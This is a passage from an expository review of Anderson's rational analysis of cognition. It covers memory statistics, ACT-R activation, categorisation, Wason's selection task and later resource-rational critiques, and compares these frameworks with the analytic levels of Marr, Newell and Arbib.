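
The context factor accounts for a finding that was central to Anderson's earlier architecture, ACT*. In the experiments, people memorised sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later had to recognise them. The more facts they had learned about the lawyer, the longer they took to recognise any one of them. Anderson called this the fan effect because he pictured the facts as paths fanning out from a concept. ACT* explained it by supposing that "lawyer" sends out a fixed amount of activation, which the paths have to share.

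Rational analysis explains it by what the word "lawyer" reveals. Need probabilities are nearly always small, and in that case a cue's contribution to the context factor is approximately

*P*(*A*|*i*) / *P*(*A*)

which is the probability of needing the memory when the cue is present, divided by its probability in general. In these experiments *P*(*A*) is about the same for every sentence. If a person knows *n* facts about the lawyer and the experimenter is equally likely to test any of them, seeing "lawyer" gives each fact a probability of 1/*n*. Someone who knows one fact about the lawyer can be sure which one is relevant. With four facts, each has a probability of 1/4, so the cue contributes a quarter as much and recognition is slower.

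The number of facts and the probability of each normally change together, but an experimenter can separate them. Suppose a person learns four facts about the lawyer, and half of the questions about the lawyer concern the fact that he is in the park. That fact has a probability of 1/2, the same as if there were only two facts, although four paths lead from "lawyer". In an experiment published in 1976, Anderson varied how often he tested the different facts about a concept and found that recognition depended on probability, not on the number of facts.

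This counts against the idea that activation divides equally among the paths, but not against spreading activation itself, since paths a person uses more often might receive a larger share. Anderson accepted that spreading activation may be how the mind keeps track of these probabilities, but he thought the probabilities explained the effect.

### Headlines, parents and e-mail

Borrowing a model from libraries left the theory resting on an analogy, and Simon complained that the predictions came from assumptions Anderson had chosen to make about the environment. Anderson and Schooler answered by measuring how often information recurs in three sources that place demands on people's memories:

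- The headlines of the *New York Times* on 730 days, from 1 January 1986 to 31 December 1987. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to remember who he is to decide whether to read the article.
- Recorded speech to children. Each word a child hears requires the child to retrieve its meaning.
- The e-mail that Anderson received from March 1985 to December 1989. Each message required him to remember something about the sender.

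For each source they took 100 consecutive days (or 100 utterances, for speech) and used the pattern of appearances to predict what would appear in the next one. "Reagan", for example, appeared in the headlines on 52 of one set of 100 days. They then calculated how often words that had appeared on 52 of the 100 days also appeared on the 101st.

In all three sources, the probability that an item would appear next was proportional to how often it had appeared recently. The probability that a word would be in the next day's headlines equalled the proportion of the last 100 days on which it had appeared. For speech to children, the probability was 0.76 times the corresponding proportion, and for e-mail senders it was 0.9 times. A word that had appeared on 20 of the last 100 days therefore had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day, while a word from 20 of a parent's last 100 utterances had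 about a 15% chance of being in the next one.

The odds of recurrence fell with the time since an item last appeared, following power functions with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for e-mail. Under the function fitted to the headlines, a word that last appeared one day ago has about a 12% chance of appearing, and one that last appeared ten days ago has about a 2.6% chance.

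Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for nonsense syllables by measuring how much effort his earlier learning saved him when he relearned a list. A power function fitted to the results he published in 1885 gives savings of about 32% after one day and 21% after 31 days. Many psychologists had expected forgetting to be exponential, like radioactive decay, so that people lose the same fraction of what remains every day. But a constant daily loss that left 32% after one day would leave almost nothing after 31. None of the three environmental sources followed an exponential function either.

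To study the effect of spacing, Anderson and Schooler selected items that had occurred exactly twice in the 100 days. If the second occurrence was recent, an item was more likely to recur when the two occurrences had been close together, but if the second occurrence was long ago, it was more likely to recur when they had been far apart. All three sources showed the same pattern as Glenberg's subjects.

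They then used these findings to write an equation for the strength of a memory. Each study of an item leaves a trace whose strength is *t* to the power −*d*, where *t* is the time since that study, and the total strength is the sum of the traces. The first trace has a fixed decay rate *d*. Later traces decay faster than the first, and the shorter the gap since the previous study, the faster they decay. With the values that Anderson and Schooler used for Glenberg's experiment, the equation gives these strengths for an item that someone has studied twice:

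| Gap between the two studies | Strength 2 events after the second study | Strength 64 events after the second study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 1.53 | 0.67 |
| 40 events | 1.39 | 0.76 |

Cramming therefore produces a stronger memory than spacing at first, but a weaker one later. Anderson and Schooler admitted that the exact form of the rule for decay rates was somewhat arbitrary. They knew of no earlier theory that had fitted practice, forgetting and spacing together, and they attributed their success to studying the environment before thinking about mechanisms.

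The curves for memory and the environment have the same shape but different exponents. Ebbinghaus's savings declined with an exponent of 0.126, much lower than the 0.73 for headlines. The theory allows for this, because the step from need odds to behaviour can change the exponent while preserving the power function, but the agreement is less impressive than if the exponents had been equal. Anderson and Schooler believed that memory has its form because the environment does, but conceded that someone could still hold that the resemblance was accidental. Human memory might also partly shape the environment, since journalists and parents rely on memory when choosing their words.

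### A prediction that failed

Anderson's formula multiplies the history factor by the context factor, which implies that the two are independent. A strong cue should therefore raise a memory's need odds by the same factor whether the person last used the memory a minute or a month ago. *Recency and Context* (Schooler and Anderson, 1993) tested this prediction in the environment and in people.

The probability that a headline contained "AIDS" was 0.018 overall, 0.75 when it also contained "virus", and 0.40 when it also contained "patients". Schooler and Anderson compared how quickly the odds of a word declined over time with and without a strongly associated word present. In both the newspaper and speech to children, the two rates were about the same, which is consistent with the formula's assumption.

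Strong cues slowed people's forgetting, contrary to the rational analysis. Volunteers read real headlines and classified each as international, national or local news. They later saw a cue word and the first two letters of a word from one of the headlines, and tried to complete that word. Over three experiments, with 32, 19 and 20 participants, the odds of recall declined with an exponent of 0.12 when the cue was strongly associated with the word and 0.22 when it was weakly associated. This difference was only marginally significant, but a fourth experiment with 33 participants found a clearer one, with exponents of 0.45 for strong cues and 0.65 for weak ones.

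Schooler and Anderson still accounted for 94% of the variation among the conditions of the first three experiments by using the newspaper's need odds. Schooler did find the predicted independence in a dissertation experiment that measured how fast people completed word fragments. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) called this one of the clearest demonstrations that the mind adjusts access to knowledge to the statistics of the environment. Together, the experiments support the claim that memory responds to both recency and context, but leave it doubtful whether the two combine exactly as the formula requires.

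### Tweets and Reddit comments

The 1991 sources were too small to show in detail how a particular pattern of past appearances affects the chance of another appearance. Anderson, Betts, Byrne and colleagues (2023), in *The environmental basis of memory*, studied this in two much larger collections, tweets from popular sources and comments from popular sections of Reddit. The statistics of the two collections were very similar, and they agreed with those of the earlier sources.

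Anderson and colleagues used existing mathematical models of memory to predict when words would recur in social-media data, and none did well. If memory matches the environment, a good model of one should be a good model of the other, so they built a new model of memory from the 1989 account of the environment. It did better than the existing models on the social-media data and on many experiments that measured the probability of recall or the speed of retrieval.

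The new model depends on a variable they call range, the span of time over which an item occurs. They found it by examining the data, not from a theory of memory. Two words might each have appeared ten times, most recently yesterday, but one has been in use for two days and the other for three months. The words have the same frequency and recency but different ranges. Range seems to serve part of the purpose that volatility served for Anderson and Milson, and a researcher can measure it directly from the record.

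*Environmental patterns predict memory performance*, from the medical news service Omnicuris, summarises a follow-up that Anderson and colleagues published in February 2026. People saw a long stream of words and judged whether each had appeared before. How easily they recognised a word correlated highly with its probability of recurring in the environment. The follow-up also used a "reciprocal square-root law", an optimal relation between an item's probability and the speed of access to it.

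One can derive such a law by assuming that a fixed amount of processing is divided among all items and that an item's speed is proportional to its share. Average retrieval time is then shortest when each item's time is inversely proportional to the square root of its probability, so an item that is four times as likely to be needed takes half as long. Researchers can use the law to predict how fast people will recognise words in an experiment from the order in which the words appear, whether that order is natural, random or evenly spaced. This is a harder test than in the 1980s, when Anderson used experiments whose results were already known.

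### Categories as a way to predict

Anderson's (1991) *Is human cognition adaptive?* presented similar analyses of how people categorise objects, infer causes and solve problems. In each case people weigh the benefit of a better answer against the effort of finding it. The analysis of categorisation was the most developed.

Anderson took the goal of categorisation to be predicting an object's properties, with its label as just one of them. Someone who recognises an animal as a dog can predict that it may bite, whether or not they know the word "dog". Experiments on categories usually teach people to apply the experimenter's labels, as if the purpose of categories were to use words the way other people do. Anderson objected that people also form categories without labels.

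Anderson's model of the environment assumes that objects fall into separate categories, and that members of each category have particular features with certain probabilities. For example, most Labradors are black and have four legs, but neither is true of all of them. The model fits biological species well, because different species do not interbreed and the members of each share a genetic code.

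A learner in such a world has to work out which categories exist while meeting objects one at a time. Anderson's algorithm compares the probability that a new object belongs to each existing category with the probability that it belongs to a new one. Suppose the four animals a child has seen all bark, have fur and walk, and the child has put them in one category. Before looking closely at the next animal, the child gives it an 80% chance of belonging to that category and a 20% chance of being something new. If the animal barks, has fur and walks, the chance that it belongs to the existing category rises to about 95%. If it chirps, has feathers and flies, the chance that it is something new rises to about 87%, and the child starts another category.

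| Next animal | Probability of the existing category | Probability of a new category |
|---|---|---|
| Barks, has fur, walks | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chirps, has feathers, flies | 0.13 | 0.87 |

(The figures assume that any two objects have a 50% chance of sharing a category, and that for a category of four animals the probability of a feature is one more than the number that have it, divided by six.)

Anderson reported that the model fitted well-known results by Medin and Schaffer better than their own model did, with one adjustable parameter instead of several. People judge an object partly by its distance from the average member of a category and partly by its similarity to particular members. The model does the same, because it splits a varied category into smaller groups when this improves prediction. It also treats a label as one more feature to predict, which explains why labels help people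 learn categories but are not necessary.

The evidence for the categorization model's assumptions about the environment is much weaker than the evidence for the memory model's. Nobody had measured the statistics of objects as Anderson and Schooler measured those of words in headlines, and Anderson said that he could not fully explain why the world's objects should divide into separate sets. Many familiar categories overlap, as "pet" overlaps with "fish", and a model that puts each object in exactly one category cannot represent this.

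### Activation in ACT-R

In 1988 Anderson was willing to treat architectures as little more than notations for the solutions of rational analysis. Within five years he had built those solutions into a new architecture, ACT-R, in which the R stands for "rational". ACT-R stores facts, such as 3 + 4 = 7, in units called chunks. Each chunk has an activation level that determines how easily the system can retrieve it.

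The activation equation comes from the formula for need odds. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the need odds is the sum of a part due to history and a part due to context. For "AIDS" in the headlines, a probability of 0.018 corresponds to log odds of about −4.0. Seeing "virus" adds about 5.1, and the result, 1.1, corresponds to the observed probability of 0.75. Anderson gives the activation of a chunk *i* in the same form:

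*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + the sum, over every element *j* of the context, of *W*ⱼ × *S*ⱼᵢ

*B*ᵢ is the chunk's base-level activation, which reflects its history of use. *W*ⱼ is the weight of an element of the context, and *S*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the association between that element and the chunk. In standard versions of ACT-R, the base level is the logarithm of a sum of decaying traces like those in the 1991 equation. Every trace usually decays as one over the square root of the time since its use.

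Suppose a child has used the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 three times, 100, 400 and 2,500 seconds ago. The traces are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and the logarithm of their sum, 0.17, gives a base level of about −1.8. The child then sees a problem that contains a 3 and a 4. If each number has a weight of 0.5 and an association of 2.2 with the fact, together they add 2.2 to the base level, so the activation is about 0.4. As log odds, this means that the fact is more likely than not to be needed. If the child sees the same problem an hour later without having used the fact again, the traces total about 0.045, the base level is about −3.1 and the activation is about −0.9. The child will take longer to find the answer, or may fail to find it.

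In ACT-R, the fan effect comes from the associations. If a number appears in *n* facts, each fact has a probability of 1/*n* given that number. The logarithm of 1/*n* is −log *n*, so ACT-R weakens each association by log *n*. Other equations use the same kind of sum to choose between strategies, combining how often a strategy has worked in the past with how well it suits the present problem.

Anderson used ACT-R to extend Simon's comparison of a person to an ant on a beach. Simon had counted the contents of memory as part of the beach. In ACT-R, simple learning processes acquire these contents from the environment, and the environment's statistics determine which of them come to mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, several theories of cognition now use activation equations derived from the rational analysis of memory, including Soar, the architecture Newell helped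 create.

ACT-R's standard equation is simpler than the environment it is supposed to reflect. Every trace decays at the same rate, so moving two studies further apart can only weaken the memory at any given delay after the second, and the equation predicts no benefit from spacing. In 2005 Philip Pavlik and Anderson restored a decay rate that varies from one study to the next, as in the 1991 equation. The standard equation also has no term for range, so a word that has been in use for months and one that appeared last week get the same activation if the sums of their traces are equal.

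## Whether rational analysis can be shown wrong

The last step of Anderson's method is to revise the theory and try again whenever a prediction fails. A researcher who follows this step never has to give up the assumption that people behave optimally, and critics have objected to this for decades. The method's best-known use outside the study of memory, on a puzzle about four cards, illustrates both its appeal and the critics' complaint.

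### Wason's four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the puzzle in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and asks which cards must be turned over to test it. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the logical answer is A and 7. The letter behind the 2 doesn't matter, because the rule also allows consonants to have even numbers.

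Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, cite results in which only 4% of people gave this answer, A and 7, while 46% chose A and 2 and 33% chose only A. Psychologists had judged these choices by the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a general law but never confirm it, and many concluded that people reason badly.

Oaksford and Chater thought the standard was at fault, and that a good investigator picks the evidence that will most reduce uncertainty. In their example, someone suspects that eating tripe makes people sick. Asking people who feel sick whether they have eaten tripe is sensible, even though no answer could refute the suspicion. Asking people who feel well could refute it, but if very few people eat tripe, nearly everyone asked will say no.

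### The value of turning a card

Oaksford and Chater compare the hypothesis that the rule holds with the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated. Someone who finds them equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and someone sure of either has none. A card's value is the average amount by which turning it reduces this uncertainty.

Suppose that a tenth of all cards have a vowel, and that a tenth of the cards without a vowel have an even number. If the rule holds, the A certainly has an even number on its other side. If letters and numbers are unrelated, the chance of an even number there is 10%. An odd number would refute the rule, and an even number would raise its probability from 50% to 91%. The average uncertainty left after turning the A is 0.24 bits, so the gain is 0.76 bits.

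A vowel behind the 7 would also refute the rule, but there is only a 5% chance of finding one. The 2 can never refute the rule, but a vowel behind it would raise the rule's probability to 84%, and a consonant would lower it to 34%. The same calculation with halves in place of tenths gives very different values:

| Card | Gain if the properties are rare (a tenth) | Gain if they are common (a half) | People who turned the card |
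|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 62% |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| K | 0 | 0 | 16% |

Oaksford and Chater calculated the percentages by combining 34 experiments with 845 participants. The order of the gains matches people's preferences only if the properties are rare. Oaksford and Chater therefore had to assume that people treat the properties mentioned in a rule as rare, which they called the rarity assumption. They defended it by pointing out that everyday categories are narrow, since very few things are tables, cars or gorillas.

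Their calculation also treats the four cards as a sample from a larger population. If the rule is only about these four cards, the letter behind the 2 doesn't affect whether it is true, and A and 7 is the right answer. The psychologist Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater (1996), in *Rational explanation of the selection task*, rejected this and defended their model both as a standard of good reasoning and as a psychological account. Everyday rules are rarely about only four objects, so it is natural to read the puzzle as a question about cards in general, but people who do so may be answering a different question from the experimenter's.

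### Tests of the rarity assumption

If the assumption is right, people should turn the 7 more often, and the 2 less often, as even numbers become more common. Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues tested this in 1997 with a simpler version of the task. Participants tested a rule about coloured shapes by drawing only from two stacks, which corresponded to the 2 and the 7. As the property in the second half of the rule became more common, participants drew more from the stack that could refute the rule and less from the other. A preference for the smaller stack would have produced the same pattern, so the experimenters repeated the test with stacks of equal size and got the same result.

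A rival explanation is that people choose whichever cards the rule names. Jonathan Evans, who called this matching bias, supported it with rules that contain "not". Given the rule "if there is an A, there is not a 2", people still tend to choose the A and the 2, which is now the logically correct choice. Oaksford and Chater can explain this too. Most numbers are "not a 2", and when a property is that common, the card that could refute the rule, here the 2, becomes more informative. To separate the explanations, they and a colleague used common categories without the word "not", and the results resembled those for rules with negations.

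In *Optimal data selection*, their 2003 review of the debate, Oaksford and Chater acknowledge that some of their attempts to change the probabilities were only partly successful. With realistic rules, such as one stating that politicians are privately educated, participants never chose the refuting card more often than the confirming one. In another experiment, some results were the reverse of what the model predicted. The model fitted them only after Oaksford and Chater assumed that participants were comparing the rule with its opposite, instead of with the hypothesis that the two properties are unrelated.

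Klaus Oberauer and two colleagues reported three experiments in 1999 and concluded that the theory does not explain the task. In two of them, telling participants how common each kind of card was had no effect on their choices. Oaksford and Chater replied that these participants were told the proportions in a pack of 1,000 cards, from which someone then drew a smaller pack at random, and might not have trusted the smaller pack to have the same proportions. Oaksford and M. Wakefield reran one of the experiments without the smaller pack and showed participants 40 cards one at a time so that they could see the proportions. The participants' choices changed as the theory predicts.

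Oberauer's other experiment did show the predicted trends, but the model fitted poorly when he used the proportions participants had been told. Oaksford and Chater got a good fit by using the probabilities that best matched participants' choices, arguing that people's private estimates differ from the stated figures. This is plausible, but it lets a theorist repair almost any poor fit. Oaksford and Wakefield did better by having participants sort 50 imaginary cards into the four possible kinds, which measured their estimates separately from the choices those estimates were supposed to explain.

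Oaksford and Chater's model would fail if every participant turned over all four cards, because no choice of probabilities would make it fit. But fitting the usual results is a weak test, since the model has two adjustable probabilities for each experiment's four percentages. It passed in 33 of the 34 experiments, and so did the main rival theories, which hold that people reason with logical rules or mental models, once Oaksford and Chater had allowed them a rate of error. The combined results favoured Oaksford and Chater's model. The experiments that changed the probabilities are better evidence, because the rival theories gave no reason to expect participants' choices to change.

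### Simon's gelatin

Simon, Anderson's colleague at Carnegie Mellon, thought that optimality explains less in such models than their proponents suppose. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he observed that the shape of a gelatin dessert can be predicted only from the shape of its mould, not from the properties of gelatin. Likewise, if people adapted perfectly, psychologists would need to study only their environment. He saw some of this view in Anderson's models, but argued that their predictions depend at least as much on "side conditions", meaning assumptions about a person's goals, knowledge, options and mental limits, as on optimality.

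Simon's example is a gourmet cook in Singapore. Knowing what is in her refrigerator and which recipes she likes will help an observer predict what she will serve tonight, but a book on optimal nutrition will not. An observer who knows these things rarely needs to assume that she cooks the best possible meal, because assuming only that she looks for a good enough one usually gives the same prediction. When he compared theories in political science, Simon likewise found that the predictions came mainly from assumptions about matters such as people's goals, and not from the principle that people are rational.

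The card puzzle supports him. Both columns of gains in the table assume that people choose the most informative cards. The best pair is A and 2 in one column and A and 7 in the other only because the columns make different assumptions about how common the properties are.

Anderson's answer is that anyone can check assumptions about the environment, and it is a good answer when someone does. For the rarity assumption, Craig McKenzie's group found in 2001 that people tend to phrase "if" hypotheses in terms of rare events. The best-fitting probabilities in the 34 experiments averaged 0.22 for the first property in the rule and 0.27 for the second. Anderson had found almost the same values, 0.25 and 0.27, for the causes and effects that people expect in a quite different task.

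For a rule about the letter A and the number 2, the actual frequencies might be 1 in 26 and 1 in 10. Participants seem to bring a habitual expectation, which the theorist infers from their behaviour. The side condition then describes something in the mind rather than the environment, and this is as hard to observe as the mechanisms Anderson had hoped to avoid.

### Whether the environment has the right structure

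The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubted that Anderson had followed his own method. In a commentary printed with Anderson's 1991 article, he argued that Anderson had begun with Bayes' theorem as his model of rationality and then assumed that the world had whatever structure made the theorem easy to apply. For example, Anderson's model of categories treats the features of an object as independent once its category is known. Anderson admitted that this assumption fails when one gene controls several features. It also fails in medicine, where doctors identify diseases by looking for symptoms that occur together.

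Gigerenzer also objected to the idea of a single environment. A rule such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 18" has the same logical form as Wason's rule, but people asked to enforce it readily check the beer drinkers and the under-18s. He cited research suggesting that they treat such rules as social contracts and look for cheats. Frequencies alone do not explain these choices. In 2003 Oaksford and Chater presented their model as an account of factual rules only.

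Gigerenzer's criticism is weak for memory, because Anderson and Schooler measured the environment, but it holds for categories, because Anderson had no such measurements there.

### Just-so stories

By 2010 psychologists were using Bayesian models to study topics from vision to language learning, and many of these models had grown out of rational analysis. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that much of this research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without considering psychological or neural processes. They compared it to behaviourism, which had also set mechanisms aside. A year later Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such models "Bayesian just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the charge as being that the theorist makes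 up an environment to fit the data.

A theorist who is free to set both a person's beliefs and her costs after watching her can show that whatever she did was optimal. Suppose that Ana, the commuter, takes an umbrella when the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain. This is optimal if getting wet is more than four times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella needlessly. Leaving it at home is optimal if getting wet is less than four times as bad. The theorist can also explain either choice by supposing that she does not believe the forecast.

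Bayesian modellers replied that Jones and Love had attacked a position nobody held. They pointed out that they study algorithms and representations, use measurements of the environment when these exist, and compare competing models. Other commentators said that models of mental processes can have the same fault, and that an earlier paper co-written by Jones and Love had used a supposedly rational model that was poorly suited to the learning problem. Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012, objecting among other things that Bowers and Davis had not compared the Bayesian approach with specific alternatives.

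These replies show that the modellers' practice was better than the critics suggested, but they do not reduce the freedom to choose assumptions, as predicting unseen results does. The encyclopedia's example is Schooler and Anderson's 1997 prediction of how recency and context combine when people complete words. Its record is mixed, but its failure in their earlier recall experiments shows that the theory cannot fit every possible result.

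Some modellers no longer claim that people are optimal. They use Bayesian mathematics to describe how people reason and estimate people's assumptions from the data. This way they avoid the charge of telling just-so stories about adaptation, but they give up Anderson's hope of deriving behaviour from the environment.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Others have kept the claim but changed what counts as optimal. Anderson had kept assumptions about mental limits to a minimum, but in resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, those limits are part of the problem that the mind has to solve. Lieder (2020) describes looking for the mental strategy that has the greatest value, where

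value of a strategy = expected benefit of the resulting behaviour − expected cost of the computation

Both quantities are averages over the situations a person might be in, given the environment and what the person has noticed. In 2014, Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh proposed a closely related approach, computational rationality. They treat the mind as a machine with fixed limits and look for the program that would do best on that machine in a given environment.

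Anderson's analysis of categories shows why computational limits are important. The ideal learner would consider every way of grouping the objects it has seen and track the probability of each. There are 15 ways to group four objects, 115,975 ways to group ten, and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty. Anderson therefore had his model keep only the most probable grouping after each new object. Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Daniel Navarro thought this shortcut was arbitrary, and in papers of 2006 and 2010 they compared it with other approximations.

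They used a particle filter, in which each particle is one possible grouping the learner keeps in mind. When a new object appears, the learner randomly assigns it to an existing or new group in each particle, according to the probabilities. Suppose an animal has an 87% chance of being something new and a 13% chance of belonging with the dogs. A learner with one particle puts it with the dogs 13% of the time, and then carries on as if that were certain. With 100 particles, the learner's estimates are close to the ideal.

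A single random particle matched people's behaviour best, and it reproduced two ways in which they depart from the ideal model. People's categories depend on the order in which they see the objects, because an early guess affects all the later ones. People also choose each answer about as often as it is likely to be right. If the ideal model gives one grouping a 90% probability and another 10%, about 10% of people choose the second, although they would be more likely to be right if they chose the first.

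The philosopher Thomas Icard then asked whether a single particle is the best choice for a mind with limited resources. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, reports that in Icard's simulations ten particles did better than fewer when thinking carried no penalty. But moving from one particle to two improved performance by only 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. If a right prediction earns 100 points more than a wrong one, a second particle is worth keeping only if the penalty for the extra thinking is less than one or two points.

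Icard inferred that a second particle must take more effort than it is worth, because people seem to manage with one. Nobody had measured that effort. The same reasoning could justify any number of particles. If people seemed to use five, one could conclude that the fifth was worth the effort and the sixth was not.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Fleig-Goldstein argues that this kind of inference can still be good science, and compares it to the history of astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and looked for a hidden cause, and in 1846 they found Neptune. He suggests that psychologists should likewise treat people as optimal and use their departures from optimality to discover the mind's limits. A new model that includes those limits will leave smaller discrepancies, which point to further limits.

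The departures are informative in the way that identical wrong answers from two students make a teacher suspect cheating. Many different procedures lead to the right answer, so agreement on it reveals little about how anyone reached it. This is close to Simon's old point that it is hard to learn how a well-adapted system works inside by observing its behavior. According to Fleig-Goldstein, Anderson's version gave researchers no guidance if revising the goals and the environment failed to produce a fit, whereas resource-rational analysis directs them to look for limits.

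He acknowledges that a discrepancy rarely identifies its cause, since several different limits could produce the same error. Astronomy also has a less encouraging example. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another hidden planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart because they could look for each planet with a telescope. Psychologists need a similar way to check for a proposed limit, independent of the error that led them to propose it.

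Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, defines a constraint as any psychological factor that impairs performance on a task. By this definition, people always do the best they can given their constraints, so the claim that they are resource-rational cannot be false. He considers this an advantage because any error must then lie in the claims about particular constraints, which researchers can test.

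He also argues that researchers should start by assuming few constraints. If they claim that a person's only limit is a finite memory, a mistake that limited memory cannot explain will refute them. If they wrongly claim a second limit as well, no behaviour will prove them wrong, because evidence of that limit might always turn up later. Assuming more rationality is therefore easier to refute, just as "all ravens are black" is easier to refute than "some raven is not black". This is a good reason to add limits one at a time, but the argument requires that every real limit eventually affects behaviour in a way researchers can recognise.

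However, one of the constraints Fleig-Goldstein lists is a tendency to take too few samples given the mental resources available. Lieder and Griffiths could count that tendency as evidence against their theory, because a person who does this is not making the best use of those resources. Under Fleig-Goldstein's definition it is another limit, so it doesn't count against the theory. Resource-rational analysis is thus harder to refute than Anderson's original version if theorists may add any constraint that fits, but easier to refute if they have to measure the constraints first.

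Some work meets the stricter requirement. In *Tight resource-rational analysis*, Dimov, Anderson and Betts (2024) studied people playing a fast video game called Space Track. They measured the relevant abilities using small separate tasks and checked their models of those abilities on other small tasks. Using ACT-R's estimates of how long each mental step takes, they then predicted how well each person would eventually play, assuming that players make the best use of their abilities. The predictions were close to the players' performance after practice. Players who had the measured abilities but never learned to use them well would have scored below the predictions. Even then, a defender could have blamed the step times taken from ACT-R, whose memory equations come from rational analysis.

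## How the three frameworks differ from Marr's levels

Psychologists who build Bayesian models usually present them as theories at Marr's computational level, and Love (2015) calls this the popular view of that level. *Thirty years after Marr's Vision* (Peebles and Cooper, 2014) lists Newell's knowledge level and Anderson's rational analysis among the reformulations of Marr's scheme. Marr's computational level, the knowledge level and rational analysis all leave out mechanism, so they apply equally to systems that work quite differently inside. But they differ in what they contain, what they assume and what they can predict, and Arbib's schemas differ from all three.

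### Contents, assumptions and surroundings

Marr's top level specifies a function and why it is the right one to compute, so it can describe a part of the body that has no goals. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, discuss his account of the retina. Marr thought the retina blurs the image slightly and then takes a second derivative, which measures how quickly a rate of change is itself changing. Leaving out the blurring, suppose a row of receptors registers light intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the differences between those are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The result changes sign where the light changes. This is useful to compute because, in the world, sharp changes in reflected light often occur at the boundaries of objects.

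A retina has no goals and chooses no actions, so it has no description at Newell's knowledge level. Newell allowed designers to treat a component as a small agent, for instance by saying that a memory knows certain facts. He regarded such descriptions as provisional, because anyone who builds the system has to replace them all with data structures and processes.

Rational analysis also needs goals, but a psychologist assigns them to a faculty such as memory. Minimising the expected cost of retrieving memories, for example, is not something people set out to do. Anderson assumes that behaviour is optimal, but Newell's principle of rationality and schema theory do not. Bechtel and Shagrir quote Marr's remark that computational theories state "that what is being computed is optimal in some sense", but Marr did not make optimality a general law from which to derive behaviour.

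The frameworks also treat the environment differently. Newell pointed out that computer system levels describe a computer and not its surroundings. For example, the register level describes an aeroplane's onboard computer but not the aeroplane. An agent's knowledge is mostly about its environment, so a knowledge-level description includes the environment, but only as the agent knows it. Rational analysis includes facts about the environment whether or not the agent knows them. Readers of the *New York Times* don't know how often a word recurs in the headlines, yet Anderson and Schooler used those frequencies to explain what people remember. Marr used physical facts to justify a function, and Arbib built an animal's physical tasks into the definition of its schemas.

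Newell's knowledge level is tied to the levels below it about as loosely as Marr's computational level is. It requires a symbol system beneath it, but any symbol system that approximates the right behaviour will do. Anderson relied even less on the lower levels. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he doubted that Marr's hardware level was yet useful for studying cognition, because the physical basis of thought was still unclear. Arbib's schemas are the most closely tied to the brain, since the effects of damage to a toad's pretectum were enough to make him revise them.

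| | Marr's computational level | Newell's knowledge level | Anderson's rational analysis | Arbib's schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | a function and why it is the right one | an agent's goals, actions and knowledge | goals, a model of the environment, a few costs | interacting units of perception and action |
| Optimal behaviour | only "in some sense" | not required | assumed, as a hypothesis | not required |
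| Environment | facts that justify the function | only as the agent knows it | a mathematical model | the physical tasks an animal performs |
| Tie to lower levels | loose | any symbol system that approximates it | computing costs only | close enough for a lesion to count against it |
| Status | a kind of analysis | a real feature of some systems | a method for testing a hypothesis | functional units to look for in the brain |

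### A number looked up a minute ago

Suppose Ana looks up a plumber's phone number, answers a question from her daughter, and picks up the phone a minute later. A knowledge-level analysis predicts that she will dial correctly, because she wants to reach the plumber and knows the number. The prediction would be the same after an hour or a year, and Newell conceded that his level handles such cases poorly.

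Anderson's analysis includes the delay in its prediction. In ACT-R's activation equation, her one use of the number leaves a trace with a strength of 0.13 after a minute and 0.017 after an hour. A number she has dialled every day for a year also has a total strength of about 0.13 a day after the last call, but it is still about 0.13 an hour later. An observer can therefore safely assume that after an hour she still knows the old number but not the new one, which is the kind of design rule that Newell lacked.

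The case is also awkward for Anderson's rational analysis. Ana is about to dial, so she will almost certainly need the number, and a memory that took full account of her plans would keep it. The analysis predicts that she will forget if memory judges need mainly by past use, but that she will remember if her intention counts as a strong cue. To explain why people in her position so often forget, a psychologist has to assume a limit on how many digits a person can hold while attending to something else, and Anderson had hoped to assume as few such facts about the mind as possible.

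Marr would have wanted to know what function Ana's memory computes and why. One candidate is that the digits she dials should be the digits she read, because a call with one wrong digit reaches a stranger. On that analysis, her lapse is a failure to compute the function, and the explanation is at a lower level. Perhaps she was repeating the number silently and her daughter's question stopped her. But a theorist could also adopt Anderson's view that memory's function is to keep available whatever is likely to be needed, in which case memory should lose most numbers after one use. Either answer fits Marr's scheme, and choosing between them requires evidence about how people use telephone numbers, which the scheme doesn't provide.

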